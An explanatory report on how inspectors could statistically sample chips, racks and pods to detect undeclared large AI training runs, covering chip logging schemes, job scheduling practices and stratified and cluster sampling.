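# Sampling racks and network domains to detect large AI training runs

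## What do inspectors look for, and in what units can a facility be sampled?

Chip sampling is a proposed way to check whether a data centre has trained a large AI model that its operator did not declare. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model does, by running it on large amounts of data. Training the largest models requires many specialised chips, such as GPUs or TPUs, working together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) defines "large-scale" as thousands of AI chips in use for several months. Inspectors would examine a random sample of a facility's chips for traces of such a run.

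Inspectors would usually be checking compliance with a compute threshold, an amount of computation above which a training run needs permission or breaks an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI, seven of which include on-site inspectors. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes an agreement, proposed in 2025, that would let monitored chips keep running existing models (inference) but not do large-scale training. Diplomacy has not got that far. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) previews talks between the United States and China on warning each other of AI safety problems and sharing ways to test advanced systems, and mentions no limits on training.

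*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) points out that anyone inside a large data centre can immediately recognise it as one. However, they cannot see what the chips have been computing, and a forbidden run uses the same hardware as a permitted one. An operator can therefore conduct a forbidden run in a known facility and declare that the chips were used for something else.

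Examining every chip would be very expensive. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes that one inspector can check at least 1,000 chips a year. The research organisation Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide (cited in Koopmanschap and Barten). At Shavit's rate, checking each chip once a year would take about 20,000 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites around the world, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

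### Shavit's inspection scheme

Shavit introduced the idea of detecting a training run from a random sample of chips. He assumes the operator is willing to break the rule, but only if it can still appear compliant. Inspectors therefore need to find only one chip that took part in the run, provided it carries a trace that the operator cannot explain away. Most of the scheme serves to produce that trace.

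A large model does not fit in one chip's memory, so the training software splits the weights into shards and places one on each chip. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly freezes the chip, copies the shard to storage that the operator keeps, and computes a hash of it. A hash is a short string of digits calculated from the data, and finding other data with the same hash is practically impossible. The firmware stores the hash in memory that nothing else can write to, or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. If the operator knew the schedule, it could swap in harmless weights just before each snapshot. The hash does not reveal the model, but the snapshot that the operator later produces must match it.

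The operator keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the data in order, the settings, and copies of the weights at intervals. Small runs are included because an inspector cannot tell from a single shard how big a run it came from.

Inspectors then pick chips at random from a directory of who owns which chip, compiled by tracking chips from the factory onward. They read the hashes from each chip, and the operator must supply the matching transcript for every hash. The two sides check each transcript on a small, isolated set of machines that both trust, re-running selected stretches of the training to see whether the results match. If the transcript is genuine, inspectors can use it to calculate how much computation the run used and detect a violation. A false transcript should fail the check. Failing to provide a transcript or refusing to hand over the chip effectively signals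 a violation.

A snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold does not prove a violation, because the operator might have stopped there. Shavit therefore guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice the threshold, and notes that rule-makers can compensate by halving the threshold they set.

The transcript check is the least finished part. Researchers had already broken earlier methods of this kind when Shavit wrote, and he left finding a provably secure one as an open problem. He conceded that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, but argued that most such attacks damage the chip in ways an inspector would find afterwards.

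Later plans rely less on the chip. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judge that the vast majority of the approaches they survey still need years of research, and argue that physical access to data centres can often substitute for the missing technology. Baker and colleagues treat on-chip logging as one of six layers of verification, alongside network taps, sensors that measure such things as power use, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They warn that the on-chip layer has severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers. Cankaya, in the working paper *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, moves the recording from the chip to devices on the network cables but keeps the hashes and the random draw. Inspectors still request a random subset of the recorded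 traffic, which the operator has to produce, so the arithmetic of sampling matters whichever device holds the record.

### The chance of missing a run

Suppose that a share p of a facility's chips took part in a hidden run, and that each of them still carries evidence of it. An inspector who examines one chip at random misses the run with probability 1 − p. The next chip misses it with very nearly the same probability, so the chance that both miss is about (1 − p) × (1 − p). For s chips the chance of missing the run is about

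(1 − p)^s

and the detection probability, the chance that the sample includes at least one chip with evidence, is 1 minus that. The formula assumes a simple random sample, in which every possible set of s chips has the same chance of selection. Turned round, it gives the sample an inspector needs for a detection probability D: s = log(1 − D) / log(1 − p), rounded up.

A hypothetical facility has 72,000 chips in 1,000 racks of 72. The racks form 10 pods of 100, and the racks in a pod share a tier of network switches. All results for this facility are calculated, not measured. A hidden run occupies 7,200 of the chips, so p is 10%. A sample of 28 chips misses the run with probability 0.9^28, or 5.2%. A sample of 29 misses it with probability 4.7%, so the inspector needs to sample 29 chips for a 95% chance of finding the run.

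The formula slightly overstates the chance that every draw misses. An inspector does not examine the same chip twice, so each miss makes the next draw slightly more likely to hit. The exact chance is 64,800/72,000 × 64,799/71,999 and so on for 29 terms, which is about three thousandths of a percentage point lower than 0.9^29.

| Chips in the hidden run | Share of the 72,000 | Sample for 90% detection | Sample for 95% | Sample for 99% |
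|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14,400 | 20% | 11 | 14 | 21 |
| 7,200 | 10% | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 3,600 | 5% | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 720 | 1% | 230 | 299 | 459 |

For 95% detection, the number of samples needed is always close to 3/p, where p is the share of chips used in the run. It doesn't depend on the size of the facility, so 29 samples would still be enough if there were ten times as many chips and the run were ten times as large. But if the number of chips grows and the run stays the same size, the inspector needs more samples. Shavit's estimates aim at 90% detection within 30 days of a run's end. Under them, catching a run the size of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 language model) takes 243 samples a year from an operator with 1,000 chips and about 24,300 from one with 100,000. For a projected run about thirty times larger, the second operator would need to provide only 771 samples a year.

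*SciCheck* (2026), a framework for checking whether someone carried out the training they report, applies the same formula in an experiment. It samples segments of a training record, some of them fabricated, and the checker re-runs ten chosen at random. With a tenth of the segments fabricated, the formula allows at most 35% of false records to pass, but 31–49% passed, depending on the kind of model. With three tenths fabricated, the limit was 3%, and 2–4% passed. The worst case was an image-recognition network for which 22 of 45 false records passed. In 21 of those 22, the ten draws missed every fabricated segment. Independent draws would usually produce fewer misses, but this was bad luck in the draw, and re-running a fabricated segment almost always exposed it.

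Sampling chips is harder than sampling files, because the formula makes three assumptions that take work to meet in a real facility. The operator must not be able to predict the draw, or it will keep the run off the chips that inspectors will sample. The inventory must be complete, since a chip that is not listed cannot be selected. And a chip that took part must still hold evidence when the inspector reaches it. Shavit's full formula multiplies p by the probability that it does (the record probability, q), which increases the required sample size. But inspectors can repeat the sampling, and if the evidence lasts, two independent rounds of 29 chips have a 0.2% chance of both missing the run.

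### From the chip to the site

So far we have treated the chip as the unit that inspectors sample. But operators install chips in larger, nested units, and inspectors could sample any of these instead. NVIDIA's NVL72 rack is a convenient current example. It holds 72 chips in 18 trays of four. Each tray is a removable server, which job-scheduling software calls a node. The rack's 72 chips also form one scale-up domain, the set of chips joined by the fastest links. A slower, usually optical network, called the scale-out network, connects these domains to one another.

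| Unit | Chips in it | Units in the example facility |
|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 72,000 |
| Tray | 4 | 18,000 |
| Rack | 72 | 1,000 |
| Scale-up domain | 72 | 1,000 |
| Pod | 7,200 | 10 |
| Building | 72,000 | 1 |
| Site | 72,000 | 1 |

The hardware determines the numbers up to the scale-up domain. From the pod upward, the numbers are specific to this example, and real facilities vary widely. Cankaya, for example, describes pods of a few hundred chips. A site may hold several buildings, and *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips uses about as much power as a small city. In the NVL72, each rack is also one scale-up domain, but inspectors can see and count racks, whereas a domain is defined by how the chips are wired together.

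### Reaching a chip

The formula counts each chip as one item and does not include the work of reaching it. No inspectorate has sampled chips to detect training runs, but *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes similar inspections for export control, meant to establish that chips are still where the exporter said they would be. Before the visit, the company gives inspectors an inventory with serial numbers and a map of its racks. Inspectors then go to the racks and compare the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the inventory.

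For a training inspection, Shavit adds two steps to the serial number check. The inspector reads the hashes in the chip's log, then checks that nobody has tampered with the parts that do the logging. The serial number is often burned into the chip and can also be read electronically, but an operator under suspicion may have faked the electronic reading. Inspecting the chip physically requires sliding its tray out of the rack, which takes all four of the tray's chips out of service and very probably stops any job that depended on them.

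Inspectors can't rely on labels alone to identify servers. A 2026 US indictment, which Avellar and Grunewald recount, alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro conspired to smuggle chips to China and had the missing machines replaced with dummy servers bearing manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from the local law firm during the inspection. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to verify who is showing them round, test whether the equipment works, and check the stickers for tampering.

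Operators can also send the sampled chips to the inspector. For operators who do not want foreign inspectors in the building, Shavit suggests using a neutral site and removing storage drives before transport. Going to the facility may be cheaper when it holds many of the sampled chips. Avellar and Grunewald propose something similar for exports, with 24 to 48 hours to ship a named chip. They expect little disruption because data centres routinely replace failed chips. They cite a study of 1,056 NVIDIA chips at a US supercomputing centre, where about 0.45% needed physical replacement each year. At that rate, the example facility would replace 324 chips a year. A monthly sample of 29 would add 348 a year, roughly doubling the number staff have to remove.

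The operator can bear that, and the work looks modest for the inspectors too: at 1,000 chips a year, one inspector needs about a week and a half to read 29. However, the work grows quickly as runs get smaller, and single chips are awkward to collect. A random sample of 29 chips from 1,000 racks will usually fall in 28 or 29 different racks. The inspector walks to each rack with an escort, has a tray pulled, which interrupts the work on it, and reads one chip. This leaves 87 other chips unread in the pulled trays and nearly 2,000 more in the same racks. Once a tray is out, most of the effort is over, and reading its other three chips would take little more. How much the inspector would learn from them depends on whether they had been working on the same job as the first chip, which depends on how the operator places its jobs.

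## Where in a facility does a large training run sit?

Operators place a training job so that its chips can exchange data quickly. The speed they need depends on how the training software divides the model. Some divisions make each chip exchange data hundreds of times per training step, while others need only one large exchange.

### Dividing a model over chips

In each training step, the software runs a batch of data forward through the model's layers, works backward through them to calculate how each weight should change (the gradients), and then updates the weights. Large runs usually combine several ways of dividing this work.

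In data parallelism, several copies of the model, called replicas, each process a different part of the batch. At the end of each step, the replicas average their gradients so they all make the same update. To save memory, a group of chips can also split one copy among them and each fetch the weights they lack just before they need them.

Pipeline parallelism divides the model by layer. If a model has 80 layers and the pipeline has eight stages, the chips in the first stage hold layers 1 to 10, those in the second hold layers 11 to 20, and so on. Each stage passes its results to the next and later gets gradients back from it. The software cuts the batch into microbatches and feeds them in one after another, so the later stages spend less time waiting for the first.

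Tensor parallelism splits each layer across chips. A layer is mostly multiplications by large matrices, and each chip holds a slice of every matrix and calculates part of the result. The chips have to combine their parts before the next calculation can start. In the usual design, they do this twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass.

Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models. A layer in such a model contains many subnetworks, called experts, and each token (a word or part of a word) passes through only a few of them. The experts are on different chips, so each chip sends its tokens to the chips that hold the experts they need, then gets the results back.

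Tensor parallelism usually produces the most traffic. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (Raffi, Pasquali and colleagues, 2026) lists message sizes for several combinations of parallelism. One of them splits Llama 3 70B, an 80-layer language model from Meta, into four tensor slices and eight pipeline stages, with 16 microbatches per step. The table below multiplies the message sizes for this combination by the number of messages that a chip in the middle of the pipeline would send. The counts are calculated, assuming the usual four tensor exchanges per layer and microbatch.

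| Kind of parallelism | Size of one message | Messages per chip per step | Total per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 33.6 MB | 640 | 21.5 GB |
| Pipeline | 134.2 MB | 32 | 4.3 GB |
| Data | 4.4 GB | 1 | 4.4 GB |

Tensor exchanges are also the hardest to overlap with computation. A chip has to wait for each one to finish, whereas it can start averaging the gradients of some layers while still working backward through others. Expert exchanges also make chips wait. In the mixture-of-experts model that Raffi and colleagues tested, these exchanges came to only 8 MB per chip, but they involved all eight chips of a group at once and recurred in layer after layer.

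The division also sets the smallest number of chips an operator can add to a run. One replica of Llama 3 70B uses 32 chips (four tensor slices times eight pipeline stages), so the operator can only add chips 32 at a time. The mixture-of-experts model has eight stages and eight expert groups, so its chips must be added 64 at a time.

### Links inside and outside the rack

All 72 AI chips in an NVL72 rack are equally close on the network, with one switch between any two. The rack has 18 trays of AI chips and nine trays of switches, with two switch chips in each switch tray. Every AI chip has 18 links, which NVIDIA calls NVLink, one to each switch chip.

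The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the AI company Reflection trained its language model Beam on racks of this type. Each chip has 1.8 TB/s of NVLink bandwidth counting both directions, so it can send 900 GB/s. Between racks, each chip has 400 gigabits per second, or 50 GB/s, which is an eighteenth of the speed inside the rack. *Provisioning Networks for AI Supercomputers* (2026) describes Microsoft racks with the same layout and up to 800 gigabits per second (100 GB/s) of scale-out bandwidth. Even if that is the rate for each chip in one direction, the links inside the rack are nine times faster.

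At Reflection's speeds, the 21.5 GB of tensor traffic in the table would take at least 24 milliseconds per step inside a rack and 430 milliseconds between racks. The 4.4 GB of gradients would take 5 milliseconds inside a rack or 88 milliseconds between racks, and the chip could transfer part of them while computing.

Measurements from a working facility show the same split. *SAKURAONE* (Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta, 2026) describes a Japanese system of 100 servers with eight chips each, where the scale-up domain is the single server. The researchers recorded one 64-server job when its network traffic peaked. On the busiest server, each chip moved an average of 502 GB/s over the links inside the server, while the busiest network port carried 22.6 GB/s. Each chip has one such port. They also trained a model the size of GPT-3 on 32 servers and timed the communication on one chip. Tensor parallelism,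 which stayed inside the servers, took 5% of the communication time, and pipeline messages between servers took 91%.

Operators therefore normally keep tensor and expert parallelism inside a scale-up domain and let pipeline and data parallelism cross racks and pods. They can break this rule if they accept slower training, and sometimes they have to because the domain is too small. *Kant* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model that divides its experts 64 ways over eight servers. A group that size is too large for the scale-up domain of an eight-chip server but fits within an NVL72 rack.

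This means that the four chips in a tray an inspector pulls out very probably all worked on the same job. Operators' scheduling practices also support this. In the training facility that *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examines, each job has exclusive use of its chips while it runs. Large jobs request chips in multiples of eight, so two of them never share an eight-chip server.

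### How schedulers keep a job together

A scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to machines, may spread a job over whichever racks have space if it treats the facility as a single list of trays. NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* warns that a 16-chip job on badly chosen trays can perform very differently from the same job inside one NVLink domain.

Slurm, a widely used open-source scheduler, handles this with blocks. A block is a group of trays with fast links between them, usually one NVL72 rack. Blocks can combine into larger blocks, such as all the racks in a pod. According to the *Topology Guide* from SchedMD, Slurm's developer, the scheduler finds the smallest level of block that can hold the job, chooses a suitable set of racks within it, and then picks the trays that fit the job most closely.

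Users can also set a segment size, which is the number of trays that must stay together in one block. The cloud company CoreWeave gives the example of a job that requests 32 trays in segments of 16. Slurm checks that 32 is a multiple of 16, divides the job into two segments, and places the first in a rack with at least 16 free trays. A segment can't span two racks, so the second goes in another rack. The job gets 128 chips, 64 in each rack, and other jobs can use the two remaining trays in each rack.

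CoreWeave recommends segments of at most 16 trays for these racks, so that a job can still use a rack in which one or two trays have failed. Its recommended default is one tray, which gives Slurm the most freedom to place jobs. With that setting, a 20-tray job might get 16 trays in one rack and four in the next. If the user sets no segment size, a job too big for one rack can go anywhere in the facility.

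Slurm also has a recent option that puts each segment of a job in a different rack, so that one rack's failure disrupts less of the job. With one-tray segments, it would place the 32-tray job on 32 racks, with four chips in each. An operator who wanted to scatter a hidden run would therefore need no special software and would have an innocent explanation. Slurm shows the option in the job's details, but those are the operator's own records.

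Slurm does less to keep a job within one pod. SchedMD says Slurm tries to use neighbouring blocks, and an administrator can define pods as larger blocks. But CoreWeave's system defines only one size of block, the rack, so its users cannot tell Slurm to keep a multi-rack job inside one pod. Inspectors can expect a large job to fill most of each rack it uses, but have less reason to expect it to fill a pod.

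Kant, a scheduler from the Chinese company ZTE, has separate rules for training and inference. A training job starts only when all its chips are available. Kant fills partly used servers before it opens empty ones and puts the parts of a job on the same server where it can. If a job needs several servers, Kant looks first under the same leaf switch (the lowest tier of the network), then under the same switch one tier up, then further away. Jobs that use expert parallelism get whole scale-up domains. Kant also groups small jobs under the same leaf switches, which leaves other groups of servers free for large ones.

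When Zeng and colleagues tested these packing rules on 8,000 chips, the share of servers only partly in use fell from 8.5% to below 1%. Kant also estimates how much a job's placement lengthens its training, based on how many more servers and switch groups the job occupies than it needs. That estimate improved for every job size except the largest, 2,048 chips.

Kant reserves a zone of servers for small inference services and spreads the copies of each service across them, so that one failure doesn't take down every copy. But it packs larger inference services into the general pool alongside training, so an inspector who saw a job filling whole servers or racks could not conclude from that that it was training.

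### Two runs on record

Reflection has published the clearest account of a large run on NVL72 racks. Its scheduler gave the main job 16 of the 18 trays in each rack, or 64 of the 72 chips. The other two trays were warm spares that ran lower-priority work until the main job needed them. This let a rack stay in use when some trays failed, and let the scheduler choose the 16 best-performing trays. The scheduler also allocates trays in powers of two, and 16 is the largest power of two below 18.

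Pretraining, the first phase, in which the model learns from a large body of general data, used 6,144 chips for 21.9 days. At 64 chips per rack, that is 96 racks. The run recovered from interruptions 103 times, and a spare tray could take over from a failed one, so more than 6,144 chips may have taken part over the whole run, even though only 6,144 were in use at once.

The same practice would spread the hidden run in the example facility over more racks. If the run used every chip in its racks, its 7,200 chips would fill 100 racks, which is exactly one pod. At 64 chips per rack, it would need 113 racks and extend into a second pod. In almost all of those racks, one chip in nine would be doing something else, and an inspector who happened to read only those chips would miss the run even in the right rack.

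A later phase of Reflection's training, reinforcement learning, is harder to locate. In this phase, the model attempts tasks, and the training software adjusts its weights according to how well it did. The phase used about 10,500 chips for around four weeks. For every chip that updated the weights, between 3.9 and 5.4 chips ran the model to produce attempts, so only about 1,600 to 2,100 chips were updating weights. The others were doing inference, which some proposed agreements would allow. An inspector could still distinguish them from an ordinary inference service, because they kept fetching new versions of the weights from the training chips. The environments in which the model attempted tasks ran on machines in four regions, rented from two cloud providers.

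SAKURAONE's 100 servers form two pods, joined by a higher tier of switches. When Konishi and colleagues trained the GPT-3-sized model again on 64 servers, the job spanned both pods. If the servers are evenly divided, each pod has 50, so the job could not have fitted in one. The operators kept four-way tensor parallelism inside the servers and 16 pipeline stages, as in the 32-server run, and doubled the number of replicas from four to eight. Communication rose from 16.4% to 19.3% of each step, so a run of this size can span pods without stalling.

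### How much chip time large jobs take

In recent records from working facilities, a few large jobs use most of the chip time. Konishi and colleagues logged the jobs of one project that adapted existing language models for medical use between December 2024 and March 2025. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* covers 3,079 language-model training jobs of at least 128 chips each. Zeng and colleagues cite figures from earlier work for facilities with tens of thousands of chips.

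| Source | Jobs counted as large | Share of all jobs | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Konishi and colleagues | 17 or more servers (at least 136 chips) | 3.3% | 73.3% |
| *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* | At least 128 chips | Not given | About half of language-model training |
| Zeng and colleagues | At least 256 chips | Under 10% | Over half |

At SAKURAONE, 76.9% of jobs ran on a single server, but together they used only 1.8% of the chip time. Large jobs last longer. Of those on 17 to 32 servers, 13.6% ran for more than a week without a break. General scientific computing has similar job sizes but different durations. *Characterizing Production GPU Workloads using System-wide Telemetry Data* (2025) finds that most jobs on Perlmutter, a US supercomputer, are small and that large ones take a disproportionate share of resources. However,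 Perlmutter's rules end every job within 48 hours.

This pattern makes some cover stories less plausible than others. Suppose the operator of the example facility claimed that the chips in its hidden run, a tenth of the total, had been running thousands of small development jobs. At SAKURAONE, all jobs on four servers or fewer used only 4.6% of the chip time, so the operator would need to explain the difference. But one project on 800 chips is weak evidence of what is normal elsewhere, and the operator could instead claim that the chips were running inference.

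None of these records covers a single job as large as the 7,200-chip example. The largest public record is from the Chinese company Alibaba. *Beyond Scalar Flexibility* (Li, 2026), which uses the record to estimate electricity demand, describes 155,410 chips in 37,707 servers, followed for 185 days. Jobs occupied nearly all of the chips, so an operator in that position would have to displace other work to fit in a large hidden run, and its customers or staff might notice.

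The Alibaba record also shows that the hardware can limit where a job fits. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) reports that most of the servers have only one or two chips. A job that needs eight chips in one server can use only 30.8% of the servers, though these hold 74.3% of the chips. If a hidden run occupied a tenth of all the chips and needed servers of this size, it would occupy 13.5% of the chips in those servers. An inspector who sampled only those servers would need to check 21 chips for a 95% chance of finding the run, instead of 29 when sampling from all servers. The smaller sample is enough only if the operator cannot use the smaller servers for the run.

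### Racks that change partners, and larger domains

In the facilities described so far, fixed cables determine which racks are close on the network. In Google's pods of TPUs, its own AI chips, the operator can change which racks are close. In the TPU v4 generation, a rack holds 64 chips wired as a 4 × 4 × 4 cube. Optical fibres run from the faces of the cube to optical circuit switches, which use small mirrors to steer light from one fibre into another. By tilting the mirrors, the operator can connect any rack in the pod to any other without moving a cable. A 512-chip job can use eight racks in different parts of the hall, and if one fails, the switches can connect another in its place.

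A floor plan of such a facility doesn't show which racks worked together, and the grouping can change from one job to the next. To sample by network group, inspectors would need the switch settings from the time of the run and a way to check them. Sampling by rack is less affected, because the wiring inside each cube stays the same.

Scale-up domains have also grown, from eight chips in servers like those at SAKURAONE to 72 in an NVL72 rack. CoreWeave's racks with Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's next generation of chips, also have 72. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 joins 384 chips across several racks, and a pod of Google's Ironwood TPUs joins up to 9,216. The TPU figure is not quite comparable because each TPU links directly only to its neighbours in a grid, so distance still matters inside the pod. The table shows how many domains the example facility and its hidden run would occupy at each size.

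| Scale-up domain | Chips | Domains in a 72,000-chip facility | Fewest domains for a 7,200-chip run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-chip server | 8 | 9,000 | 900 |
| NVL72 rack | 72 | 1,000 | 100 |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 384 | About 188 | 19 |
| Ironwood pod | 9,216 | About 8 | 1 |

An operator who wants fast links among a group of 64 chips has to put them all in one rack if each network domain is a single rack. If a domain covers several racks, the operator can use a few servers from each and keep the fast links, and so has less reason to fill any one rack with a single job.

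## Does sampling whole racks or pods find a run with less work than sampling single chips?

Examining whole racks instead of single chips multiplies the work and finds almost nothing extra, because a large job usually fills the racks it uses. When one job fills a rack of 72 chips, an inspector who has read one chip learns nothing from the other 71. Racks and pods are more useful for deciding which single chips to read. If a run fills a pod, a sample organised by pod can find it with about a third of the readings that a random sample needs.

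The calculations below assume that the hidden run uses every chip in 100 of the example facility's 1,000 racks, and that all of those chips still hold evidence when the inspector reads them. In practice, some chips would have lost their records.

### Three ways to draw the sample

Inspectors who draw 29 single chips from the whole facility have a 95.3% chance of finding the run. They could instead draw 29 racks at random and read either every chip in them (cluster sampling) or one randomly chosen chip in each (a simple form of two-stage sampling).

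| Plan | Racks opened | Chips read | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 chips from the whole facility | Usually 28 or 29 | 29 | 95.3% |
| 29 racks, reading every chip | 29 | 2,088 | 95.5% |
| 29 racks, reading one chip in each | 29 | 29 | 95.5% |

Both plans that draw racks succeed if at least one of the 29 racks belongs to the run. The first rack misses the run with probability 900/1,000. If it does, the second misses with probability 899/999, and so on. The chance that all 29 racks miss is 4.5%. With 28 racks it is 5.01%, just too high to meet the target.

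Drawing racks does slightly better than drawing single chips because the inspector never opens the same rack twice. The number of chips the inspector reads in each rack doesn't affect this gain, but it greatly affects the work. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips a year, one inspector would need just over two years to read 2,088 chips, instead of a week and a half.

An inspector with time for 72 readings would have a 10% chance of finding the run by taking them all from one rack, but a 99.95% chance by taking them from chips across the whole facility. Reading 2,088 single chips would give a 95% chance of finding a much smaller run that used only about 100 chips.

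### The design effect

Statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, which is the number of items a sampling plan needs divided by the number a simple random sample needs for the same precision. It depends on how many chips the inspector reads in each rack, m, and on how alike the chips in a rack are.

To derive it, we give each chip the value 1 if it took part in the run and 0 if it did not. A randomly drawn chip has the value 1 with probability p, and the variance of its value (a measure of how much it varies from draw to draw) is p(1 − p). The likeness of chips in a rack is the correlation ρ between the values of two different chips from the same rack. It is 1 when the two values always match and 0 when knowing one does not help predict the other.

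Suppose the inspector reads m chips in one rack and adds up their values. The variance of the total has two parts. Each chip contributes its own variance, which gives m × p(1 − p). Each chip also varies together with the m − 1 others, which adds m(m − 1) × ρ × p(1 − p). Together these make

m × p(1 − p) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

If the m chips had come from separate random draws, the total would have had a variance of only m × p(1 − p). The design effect is the ratio of the two:

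design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Adding more racks increases both variances in the same proportion, so the ratio stays the same.

In the example, every rack is either entirely in the run or entirely outside it, so ρ is 1. If the inspector reads whole racks, m is 72 and the design effect is 1 + 71 × 1 = 72, so the 2,088 chips in 29 racks give only as much information as 2,088 / 72 = 29 random chips. If the inspector reads one chip per rack, m is 1 and the design effect is 1, so each chip gives as much information as a random chip.

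Few real racks would be this uniform. If the hidden run used only 64 of the 72 chips in each rack, as Reflection's main job did, ρ would be 0.87 and the design effect of reading whole racks would be 63. The design effect describes how precisely a sample estimates the share of chips in the run, while an inspector only needs to sample one of the run's chips. When racks are nearly uniform, measuring the chance of doing that gives almost the same answer as the design effect.

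The same reasoning applies to every unit that the run fills completely:

| Unit that inspectors read whole | Chips in it | Units for 95% detection | Chips read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | 1 | 29 | 29 |
| Tray | 4 | 29 | 116 |
| Rack | 72 | 29 | 2,088 |
| Pod | 7,200 | 10 | 72,000 |

An inspector who has pulled out a tray to read one chip therefore gains nothing by reading the other three, as long as all four hold evidence. Pods are the worst unit to read whole. The run fills one of the ten pods, so reading nine gives a 90% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance requires reading all ten.

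Across many facilities, a design effect of 72 would make inspection impractical. Shavit estimates that to find a run of about 10^25 operations among 10 million chips worldwide, inspectors would have to read about 232,000 chips a year, which would take about 232 inspectors. If all the chips were in 72-chip racks and inspectors read the whole rack each time, they would make 16.7 million readings a year, more than the number of chips in his scenario. This would take about 16,700 inspectors.

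### Pods as strata

Racks and pods are uniform inside, which makes them wasteful to read whole but useful as groups for stratified sampling. In this method, inspectors divide the facility into groups, called strata, and sample from every group. It works best when each group is uniform, because one item is then enough to represent its group. Cluster sampling works best when each group contains the same mix of items as the whole facility, because one group can then represent the others.

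If a run fills one of the ten pods, inspectors who read one randomly chosen chip in each pod will find it with certainty, because the chip from the run's pod must have taken part. Ten chips drawn at random from the whole facility find the run only 65% of the time (1 − 0.9^10), because often several come from the same pod and none from the run's pod.

Sampling one chip from each of the ten pods is certain to find the run only if the run fills a pod. If the run used 64 chips per rack, it would take up 8/9 of one pod and 1/9 of another, and the sample would find it 90% of the time. The chance would fall to 75% if the run were split evenly between two pods, and to 65% if the operator spread it evenly over all ten.

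This last figure is the lowest possible chance of detection. The chance that all ten chips miss is the product, over the ten pods, of the share of each pod's chips that were not in the run. Moving the run around changes these shares, but their average stays at 0.9. A product of ten numbers with a fixed average is largest when the numbers are equal, so the chance of a miss is at most 0.9^10, the same as for ten random chips. Sampling one chip from each pod is therefore never worse than sampling ten random chips, and is usually better.

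Inspectors can reach 95% detection by reading three chips in each pod. These 30 readings have at least a 95.8% chance of finding the run however the operator places it, and the plan takes only one more reading than a simple random sample. Detection is certain if the run fills a pod and nearly certain if it almost fills one.

Inspectors can also use racks as strata by reading one chip from each of the 1,000 racks, which is certain to find any run that fills at least one rack. With single random draws, they would need to read about 2,930 chips for a 95% chance of finding a 72-chip run. If inspectors care about runs that small, sampling by rack requires almost two thirds fewer readings, but they have to open every rack.

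### Pods and racks of different sizes

Real pods are rarely all the same size. If inspectors sample the same number of chips from each pod, they check the smallest share of chips in the largest pods, and an operator who knows this will put the run there.

Suppose the same 72,000 chips form five pods: two of 300 racks, two of 150 and one of 100. If inspectors sampled two chips from each pod, they would miss a 7,200-chip run in a 300-rack pod 44% of the time, because the run takes up a third of the pod and (2/3)² is about 0.44. They would miss it 11% of the time in a 150-rack pod and never in the 100-rack pod, which the run would fill.

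One remedy is to work out how many chips each pod needs for 95% detection if the entire run is inside it.

| Pod size | Share of the pod that the run fills | Chips needed from each such pod | Number of such pods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 racks | 1/3 | 8 | 2 |
| 150 racks | 2/3 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 racks | All | 1 | 1 |

This comes to 23 chips, six fewer than a simple random sample, but it works only if the run stays in one pod. If half the run were in the 100-rack pod and half in a 150-rack pod, sampling these 23 chips would find it 85% of the time.

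Sampling each pod in proportion to its size is safer. At one chip for every 2,400, rounding up, inspectors would read nine chips in each 300-rack pod, five in each 150-rack pod and three in the 100-rack pod, or 31 in all. This keeps the guarantee of at least 95.8% wherever the run is, because a pod three times as large gets as many draws as three separate pods would.

Racks can differ in size as well. Suppose a facility has some racks of 72 chips and some of 32, and inspectors are equally likely to select any rack and read one chip in each rack they select. A chip in a small rack is then more than twice as likely to be read as a chip in a large one, so the operator would prefer to use the large racks. Inspectors can correct this by making each rack's chance of selection proportional to its number of chips.

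Election auditors have the same problem with batches of ballots. *Next Steps for the Colorado Risk-Limiting Audit (CORLA) Program* (2018) recommends selecting batches with higher probability if they have larger error bounds, meaning they could hide more miscounted votes. An operator can use at most all the chips in a rack, so the natural bound for a rack is its number of chips.

### Every hundredth rack

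Inspectors could also use systematic sampling, which means picking a random starting rack among the first 100 and reading one chip in that rack and in every hundredth rack after it. In the example, this again gives ten readings. If the run occupies 100 consecutive racks, one of the ten must fall inside it. Unlike a sample divided by pod, this works even if the run crosses the boundary between two pods.

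Reading racks at a fixed interval from a random start fails if the run's layout repeats at the same interval. Suppose each pod's racks have 100 consecutive numbers, the interval is 100, and the run occupies the first ten racks of every pod. If the random start falls on one of those ten racks, all ten readings hit the run; otherwise they all miss it. The chance of finding the run is therefore 10%, no better than reading a single chip.

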